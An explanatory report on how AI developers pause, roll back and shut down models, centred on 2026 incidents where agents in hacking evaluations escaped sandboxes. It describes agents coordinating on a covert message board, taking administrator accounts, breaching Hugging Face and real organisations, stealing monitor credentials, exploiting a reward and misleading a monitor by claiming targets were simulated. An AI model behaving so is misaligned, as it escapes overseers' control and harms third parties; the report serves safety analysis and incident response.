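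On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it. On a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

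OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was rated Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly had a model that it rated Critical but could not yet protect, which is the situation the halting rule was written for. The partial pause in August was milder than a halt to all further development, but it let OpenAI continue the alignment work and tests it needed to make the model safer.

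OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards included a comparison with Sol. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring had to deal with the rest. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, the models got very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, a true rate of up to about 3% would still be consistent with the result. The tests also covered only a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew to look for.

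The model went on sale in September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and then to include defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

### The dispute over the July models

Some critics thought OpenAI should have applied the Critical rule before Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and a more capable research prototype took part in the July break-in. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several specialists who thought the models had probably crossed the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it looked "awfully like" the prototype met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the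 Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws.

Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in July were serious enough. A stricter reading might require an exploit that gives control of a computer's operating system. But this objection applies only to the first of the two ways to reach the threshold. The second requires a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal, so the dispute there is over whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was well defended.

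OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of its board's safety committee. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI repeated that earlier models, including Sol, were rated High, and did not mention the prototype.

The later decision on Astra somewhat strengthens the critics' case. The examples OpenAI published came from browser software and one operating system, although the first part of the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI apparently weighed all the evidence instead of checking each word of the definition. If it had judged the prototype the same way, a real break-in at another company would have counted for a lot. Still, Astra's tests included full control of an operating system, the kind of evidence Johnson thought might be missing in July.

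A Critical rating in July would have required OpenAI to halt development of the prototype until it had specified better safeguards. The company paused some training anyway, but a rating would have made the pause an obligation, and the public could have asked whether OpenAI had met the conditions for ending it.

A similar argument had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said the company had skipped required protections against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework partly supports both sides, because it mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk but does not make it a condition in the list of required safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness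 Framework* had already criticised the 2025 text as "underspecified", while calling it an improvement on the previous version.

### Pauses that no rule required

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the companies' most significant pauses. OpenAI paused development over safety for the first time, according to Forlini. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that in one of these incidents, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

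In November Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had also held back the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

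Companies that had weakened their promises to pause still paused when they thought it necessary. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, which counts against the fear that a company cannot afford to stop alone. One day's trading is weak evidence, because customers had not yet had a chance to move to a competitor with a newer model.

Nobody outside the company can predict such pauses or check whether they have lasted long enough. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but he did not say what would satisfy it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

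Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. He still considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic will voluntarily try a shorter waiting period of 14 days, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

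## How a model is slowed, rolled back or shut off

A deployment correction is any change that limits a model already in use, from a lower usage limit to full withdrawal. Most are much milder than switching the model off. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues sorted these corrections into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its abilities or features, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. They wanted developers to have mild options ready because a company will hesitate to act early if its only choice is to cut off every customer.

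The framework covers only models that a developer offers to customers and still controls, so it leaves out training runs and internal tests, where some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began. The table adds measures for both and is ordered roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What it stops | Who bears the cost | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate | Fast or large-scale misuse | Heavy users | Everything, but more slowly |
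| Block an account | One known user | That user, or the victim of a stolen key | The same person's other accounts |
| Tighten filters | Answers on a dangerous subject | People with honest questions about it | The model on every other subject |
| Remove a tool or ability | Actions that need it | Customers whose products use it | The model, which may find another route |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that arrived with the update | Users who preferred the new version | The earlier version, with its own faults |
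| Suspend the model | All use by customers | Every customer | The lab's other models and its internal copies |
| Halt training or tests | Further learning, or an agent's work | The lab's researchers | Models already in service, and anything an agent has set up elsewhere |
| Lock the weights | New copies and new uses | Anyone who needs to study the model | Copies already loaded or stolen |

### Limits, blocks and filters

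The first four measures change the software around the weights, so a developer can often apply them within minutes. The simplest is a rate limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest capping the number of prompts, users, calls the model makes to other software, or apps that customers build on the model.

Suppose a criminal operation needs 60,000 prompts, and each account may send 1,000 an hour. With one account, the operation takes two and a half days. If the developer cuts the limit to 100 an hour, it takes 25 days, which gives investigators more time to find it. But a criminal with 25 accounts could still finish in one day. A rate limit works only if extra accounts are hard to get, and the trade in stolen keys makes them easier to get. Nor does a rate limit address a danger that comes from a single answer.

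The same limits also affect honest customers. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case of agents destabilising a small country, the company lowers its hourly limit again but exempts an allowlist of approved customers, including emergency services and energy companies. Everyone else is subject to the lower limit for several months while the company identifies the attackers and adds other protections.

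An allowlist works only if the accounts on it are secure. In a second scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a stronger model's filters, faster than its developer can repair the filters. The developer considers keeping the stronger model available to approved customers, but withdraws it from everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

Some restrictions make the model itself less useful. A developer can shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) or reset a session after a certain number of prompts. Either change makes it harder for an agent to carry out a long plan, but also harder for a lawyer to ask about a long contract.

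Developers have adopted much of the 2023 list. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded, lists methods including identity checks, tiered access, limits on what a model may do in other systems, and interventions in proportion to the concern. The report doesn't establish that every developer uses all of them, but OpenAI can apply stricter filters to a single suspicious account, and Anthropic's filter passes some questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer.

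### Removing a tool

Taking away a tool, such as web browsing, limits what a model can do but doesn't change what it tries to do. OpenAI ran into this problem shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents in its research systems had taken control of Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt server online early the next day and blocked the flaws it knew the agents had used.

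Less than two days later, agents reached the public internet by exploiting a different flaw in the same software. The repair had closed one route, but the agents still had hard tasks and a reason to look for another. Removing a tool is most useful when the tool is the only way to cause the harm, or when removing it gives staff time to change the model or its task.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, and the case is unusually well documented because the company published an account of its mistakes.

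The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and newer data. One added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This probably pushed the model towards flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

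OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Results from its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The only warning came from some expert testers who were uneasy about the new version, and OpenAI discounted their concerns because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

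That trial was a poor check for flattery, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably helped cause the problem. If users reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in the trial too.

Users quickly noticed and widely reported that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The model praised almost any idea a user put to it. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had no explanation for the change.

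OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and started the 24-hour rollback on Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI moved them back at a steady pace, the average user stayed on the faulty version for 12 hours after the rollback began, though with the improved system prompt.

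Some users therefore had the new version for about five days, and the rollback took up only the last day. An instant switch on Monday would have shortened that time by at most a day, while a good test for sycophancy before launch could have prevented all five. OpenAI added such tests to its process afterwards. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

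Because the fault seemed to come from a combination of changes, OpenAI could not quickly remove one and keep the rest, so the rollback also removed the intended improvements. The earlier version may also have had the fault. OpenAI described its answers as "more balanced", and said it would make further changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

### Suspending a model

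O'Brien and colleagues list four kinds of shutdown. A developer can remove a model from the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, destroy the model and its associated data, or keep it out of use until independent reviewers approve its return. Removing a model from the market is by far the easiest of these to reverse.

Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once customers had built it into many different products. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 provides little evidence either way, because both models were new and the company was responding to a government directive.

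Engineers usually design nuclear power stations, stock exchanges and lifts so that an emergency stop is safer than continuing. The developer of a general-purpose model can't assume this, because it may not know everything that customers use the model for. A sudden withdrawal might only annoy someone drafting an email, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that it could cause deaths or serious economic harm in certain industries.

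One recommendation is to arrange fallbacks in advance. A customer that uses the model for safety-critical work might switch to a less capable model or to human operators. The customer also has to test the switch, since software written for one model may not work properly with another, and a company that has not had people handle calls for two years may no longer have the staff to do it.

Fallbacks also affect the developer's decision to suspend a model. If the developer knows that hospitals and power companies can manage without the model for a day, it can suspend the model on moderate evidence of danger and investigate afterwards. Otherwise, it has to weigh an uncertain danger against the harm that a suspension might cause, and it may wait too long.

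### Halting training and tests

Halting training stops a model from learning anything more. Labs regularly save checkpoints, copies of the weights from particular points in training, so they can usually pause a run and resume it later without losing much work. A pause mainly hurts the lab, by delaying its research and leaving its chips idle.

A pause doesn't remove what the model has already learned. In May, OpenAI's agents improvised a message board on the package server and used it to share requests and techniques. In July, agents built on the research prototype, which OpenAI had trained partly during that period, found another way to build one. If training has rewarded such behaviour, the lab may have to return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, or train the model further to correct it. OpenAI plans to set thresholds that determine whether staff contain the problem immediately,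 correct it while training continues, or fix it before the next run.

Tests need a separate way to stop, because a lab may run the same test many times at once, with several models. After the July incident, OpenAI began developing company-wide tools that let staff find and halt evaluations by the type of workload, the type of agent or the task. Each choice would have had a different effect in July:

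- By task, staff could have halted every run of ExploitGym, the hacking test that many of the agents were taking. The same models would have continued with other work.
- By agent, they could have halted everything that used the research prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, so they would have had to select both models.
- By workload, they could have halted all cybersecurity evaluations. This would have caught both models in those tests, at the cost of stopping harmless runs as well.

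Ending one run at a time would not have been enough, because the agents left credentials and instructions on the message board, where agents in other runs found and used them. Staff can't know at first which agents have read the messages, so in this situation they should start with the broadest halt and then let the harmless runs resume.

Even a complete halt leaves behind whatever the agents have set up. In May, agents put a small relay program on Hugging Face's service and used it to reach the internet. In June they created two administrator accounts on the package server. On 9 July they obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. Staff have to find each of these in the logs and delete or cancel it. Some may be on another company's machines, and the lab needs that company's help to remove them.

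OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds once staff have identified it, but it doesn't shorten the search for other affected jobs or the clean-up, which may take far longer.

OpenAI's technical report also includes a plan to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, arrange for the company to notify those affected, and approve a restart. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers in 2023 to decide who has this authority before an incident occurs. In July 2026, OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but after the break-in it was still adding a protocol for misbehaving agents.

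### Locking the weights

A lab can lock a model's weights by limiting which people and machines may read the stored file. This makes the weights harder to steal and prevents anyone else in the lab from starting a new copy. It does not stop a copy already running, because a server loads the weights into its own memory before answering requests. To take a model fully out of use, the lab has to lock the file and stop every server that has loaded it.

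Deleting the weights goes further, but it destroys evidence. Investigators may want to run the model again to find out why it misbehaved, or to check whether a new monitor would catch it. METR found that investigators could no longer do this with the research prototype behind most of the July break-in. Keeping a locked copy on an isolated machine, available only to investigators, would preserve that option but leave some risk of theft.

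### Why there is no single switch

A developer that had to comply with the AI Kill Switch Act would need many separate controls, rather than a single switch, to stop a model everywhere. Some copies of the model serve customers on the developer's own servers and other companies' clouds, and its researchers may be running more for coding, tests or training other models. Different teams manage these systems, and a command that stops the public service may not reach the research systems.

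Each additional platform a model runs on is another place where a shutdown can fail. If a model runs on four platforms, each with an independent 95% chance of completing a shutdown within an hour, the chance that all four finish on time is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A shared fault, such as an out-of-date list of servers, could make several fail together. The developer also needs a way to confirm that each platform has stopped, since it may not be able to tell a completed command from an unanswered one.

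A rollback helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. A jailbreak that works on the current version may also work on the previous one, which probably had similar safety training. In July, moving the agents from the prototype back to Sol would not have been a reliable fix, because OpenAI found that Sol also often attacked surrounding systems when it ran without its production safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer also withdraw earlier versions when it can't tell whether they are safe.

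The developer can prepare for a rollback by testing old versions against new attacks and keeping at least one ready to run. This takes computing capacity that could otherwise serve customers. Old versions also become less suitable as customers change their software to use newer features.

Automatic and manual controls fail in different ways, which is another reason to have both. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic restrictions where a failure could spread quickly, and manual ones where monitoring may miss the problem or the decision needs careful thought. A false alarm that shuts down a model with millions of users would do great damage, so it makes sense to automate the mild measures first, to give people time to decide what else to do.

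### Evidence of readiness

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has made the most specific public statement about rollback speed. It reported in a Future of Life Institute survey that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. It said it could also tighten safeguards or switch off particular abilities, such as web browsing, across its whole service. The company reported carrying out at least one full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. It also said it had a written response plan with a threshold for action, a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster.

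All of this is Z.ai's own account, and the institute found no formal public plan to support it. The entry doesn't say whether the drill included a rollback or how long one took. Z.ai's 12 hours is half the time OpenAI needed to roll back GPT-4o, but it is only what Z.ai says it can do, whereas OpenAI carried out a real rollback with hundreds of millions of users. Rolling back Z.ai's hosted service also wouldn't affect any weights that people had already downloaded.

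Among the seven other companies in the same comparison, the institute found an early sketch of a control plan at Google DeepMind, without technical details, and no public plan at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. It did quote relevant parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks. OpenAI gave examples of safeguards for internal use, including human approval of an agent's actions and a log that nobody can edit. Anthropic promised that, once its AI could do the work of junior researchers, it would present an argument that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

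These entries are weak evidence about which company could stop a model fastest. A company that published nothing may still have good controls, as OpenAI's rollback in 2025 suggests. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai a D overall and an F for existential safety, which covers the most extreme risks from AI. Restoring an older chatbot quickly is useful, but it is a small part of controlling a model that might resist being stopped.

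Guidelight AI Standards, the nonprofit Steven Adler co-founded, found that few leading labs had published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. Some labs may be preparing in private. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are drawing up contingency plans and rehearsing scenarios in which an AI runs out of control.

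Labs have reason to keep parts of these plans secret, because the details could help an attacker, or an agent with web access, get around them. They could still publish drill results without revealing how each control works. The most useful figures would be the time from the decision to the last server stopping, the number of copies that staff missed at first, and the share of safety-critical customers whose fallback worked. A lab should also run some drills without warning and at night or on a weekend, since OpenAI's staff discovered the GPT-4o fault on a Sunday and the agents broke into Hugging Face between a Saturday and a Monday.

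## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: detection and shutdown

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, while taking the ExploitGym hacking test. An OpenAI team had noticed related behaviour in late May, and a security tool had raised an alert about it in June. But OpenAI did not halt the test over the agents' behaviour until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own. OpenAI shut down the last known version of the model family behind most of the break-in ten days later.

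Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July and does not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so no outsider has confirmed what OpenAI's staff knew and when. Hugging Face's records support the dates of the break-in, though, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. More evidence may come out in court or through state authorities, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

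The table lists the main delays, with times in UTC. The causes are partly judgements, because OpenAI has published many dates but few of its staff's reasons.

| From | To | Delay | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, about 26 May | OpenAI begins stopping the test, 19 July | 54 days | Unclear authority: the warning did not reach the right leaders |
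| Security alert, 27 June | OpenAI begins stopping the test, 19 July | 22 days | Misread signal |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Next reported alert, 19 July | 11½ days | Missing signal |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in, 20 July | 9 days | Missing signal |
| Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the test, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Tracing the cause, and probably slow tooling |
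| OpenAI begins stopping the test, 19 July | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 10 days | Slow tooling: staff had missed a copy |

From the first warning to the last shutdown, the whole process took 64 days.

### Warnings in May and June

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on Artifactory, the internal package server, asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were supposed to work separately, but others found such notes and began writing their own. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the server to exchange notes and agents going online without permission.

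OpenAI therefore had a signal about six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the server's failure in July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI has not said whether the team reported what it saw, or whether anyone on the team could have stopped the training. OpenAI's later plan to clarify who can stop a run suggests that the rules were unclear in May.

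The delay gave training more time to reinforce the behaviour. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced the research prototype, it found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on.

Anthropic acted faster on a milder warning in February. It noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint without these habits, and changed the training tasks.

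OpenAI's next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for ways to connect to other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as both a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

The detection worked and the investigation found the source, but staff misjudged how serious the incident was, perhaps because hacking looks normal in a test where agents are told to hack. They also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before. OpenAI reports finding evidence of that only on 5 July, so the agents kept those rights for more than a week.

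Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but oddly, the leaders in charge of the response a week later did not know about it. Either the responders did not pass the finding on, or it did not seem important enough to mention. OpenAI's account is unclear on which.

### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, the package server crashed under heavy use by the agents. While restoring it the next day, staff found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken control. They opened a security incident at 19:50, took the server offline and began to rebuild it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, at most about 24 hours later.

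The decision to restart may have been the most damaging mistake. To stop the test on 27 June, staff would have had to interrupt it while it was running, on limited evidence. By 5 July they had proof that agents had taken over a server, and they could have kept the tests off while they found out why.

Instead, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. It blocked the known route and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. Both steps were sensible, but someone who knew about the messages in May would have had reason to investigate the agents as well as the server, and to keep the tests off in the meantime. OpenAI's new plan specifies who approves a restart, so unclear authority may have contributed, along with the misread signal.

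OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. The failures showed that the new restrictions were working, but the attempts were another small warning that something was still trying to connect to the outside.

Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs launched after the restart. An earlier stop would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to understand the agents' behaviour, or had run no similar tests until it did.

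### Eleven days without an alert

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of over 500 an hour. Heavy activity had crashed the old server on 4 July, but the rebuilt one kept running, so no outage attracted attention.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these evaluations, so the on-call staff lacked a signal they could not have made up for, however skilled they were.

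Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean it detected the attack on about the first day. Activity also fell because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

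Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data, because it had no reason yet to suspect its own agents.

OpenAI and Hugging Face realised on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI had found some Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked for help cancelling them, but Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI made the connection. The name of OpenAI's package server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July, comparing records then could have saved three days.

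Those three days also mattered to OpenAI, because from 13 to 19 July its agents turned back to the company's own network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster (a large group of connected computers).

### The afternoon of 19 July

The alert that finally led to a stop came on a Sunday. OpenAI's timeline shows what the agents did while staff were responding:

- 12:03: The monitoring tool flags unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server.
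- 14:43: Agents steal access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.
- 15:59: Agents gain full control of a machine underneath the package server.
- 16:48: An agent creates a new administrator account.
- 17:34: Agents complete one of the hacking tasks that the test had set.
- 17:37: Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.

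Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, eight hours after the agent had created it.

The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted later would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But OpenAI wrote that rule for monitors that read an agent's reasoning. The alert on 19 July came from a security tool and concerned odd account activity, so staff first had to find out which workload was causing it.

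OpenAI has not said how much of the five and a half hours went to tracing the cause and how much to stopping the runs. Its later work on tools for halting evaluations suggests that responders lacked a quick way to stop them. The shutdown itself also took time, and OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym launches only by 20 July.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six sets of running software the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. On 19 July, one group of agents had regained administrator access with a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left behind. This group used a different model from the two in the Hugging Face break-in, so stopping only those two models would not have stopped it.

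OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role in the incident on the day it discovered that role. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, two days before Congressman Lieu's office announced the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Finding every copy

The models kept running elsewhere in OpenAI's research after the evaluation was stopped. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research prototype's model family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference related to the prototype and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic.

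The report of a complete shutdown had therefore been wrong for six days. OpenAI had a clear signal and had decided to stop, but it had no complete list of what was running. A checkpoint with little traffic is especially easy to miss because it uses few resources and has few users who would mention it.

The remaining copy was probably less dangerous than it would have been a week earlier. On 20 July OpenAI had blocked outgoing network access from the research environment where agents ran their code, and it later let work resume only under new restrictions. OpenAI has not reported any harm from the last checkpoint. But a six-day gap could matter much more with a model that was trying to avoid shutdown.

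### Safeguards that OpenAI had left out on purpose

OpenAI's main reply is that it deliberately left out safeguards that its customers' models have, so that the tests could measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI says that in a normal product, its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. It also ran auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on records from the incident. In preliminary experiments, auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The usual system prompts and surrounding software also made models far less likely to attack infrastructure.

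This is a good reason to think that ordinary ChatGPT users faced much less risk of the same behaviour, but it does little to explain why OpenAI took so long to notice the attack. The classifiers would have blocked even honest attempts to solve the test, so they were never a realistic way to catch the break-in. Similarly, when Anthropic ran its own cyber classifiers on records of its incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise.

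The test justified switching off the filters, but OpenAI could still have monitored the agents, because a monitor that only reads an agent's work and alerts staff need not interfere with the measurement. OpenAI had such monitors but had not extended them to these evaluations, and it accepts that this gap was a factor in the incident.

Anthropic's results also show that these after-the-fact tests can vary widely. Its equivalent of auto-review would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in one incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's in another, but only 7% of an internal research model's in a third. A separate monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, which the monitor treated as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI has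 given no comparable percentages for auto-review, so its "most" is hard to interpret.

The June alert showed that more flags would not necessarily have led to a faster stop either. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

### Anthropic's slower detection

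OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and that Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

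The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took between 12 and 16 weeks to find them. In August it found a fourth, from January, six to eight months after it happened. The first search had covered about 141,000 records but missed a set that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

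All four delays were mainly due to a missing signal. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

Anthropic's same-day halt was easier to carry out than OpenAI's apparently much slower response, because the runs that had caused the harm were already over and nobody had to track down active agents across a network. The halt shows that Anthropic was willing to stop its tests on early evidence, unlike OpenAI's staff in June, but it gives little indication of how quickly Anthropic could end an attack in progress.

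Each of Anthropic's runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given a real-time monitor many chances to raise an alert. But the most damaging steps could be much shorter. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The library's own security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, so a person who took an hour to act on the upload would have been too late. An earlier alert, while the model was trying to get a phone number and an email address to register an account, could have prevented the upload.

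Publishing quickly also led Anthropic to give an explanation that it later revised. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' alignment, partly because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. After further tests it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should have been more careful about taking their statements at face value. Early disclosure was still useful because it let the affected organisations start repairs, but Anthropic could not give a reliable account of the cause within a week.

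### Missing dates at Meta and Google

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. It said a configuration error by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague", and it lacks the detail needed to calculate how long Meta took to notice or respond.

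Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta for a time-stamped account of events from the model's first unauthorised action to the final repairs, including when Meta detected the activity and when it notified the organisations affected (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked whether staff had monitored the test in real time and, if not, which automated systems should have stopped it. Meta had until 7 September to reply. Without the time of detection, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta found the problem in minutes or only when it checked its records after the other companies' disclosures.

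Willison (2026) notes that Google knew in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems, but disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it identified the target as real.

A model that stops by itself once may not do so again. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same incident.

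## Shutdown by government order

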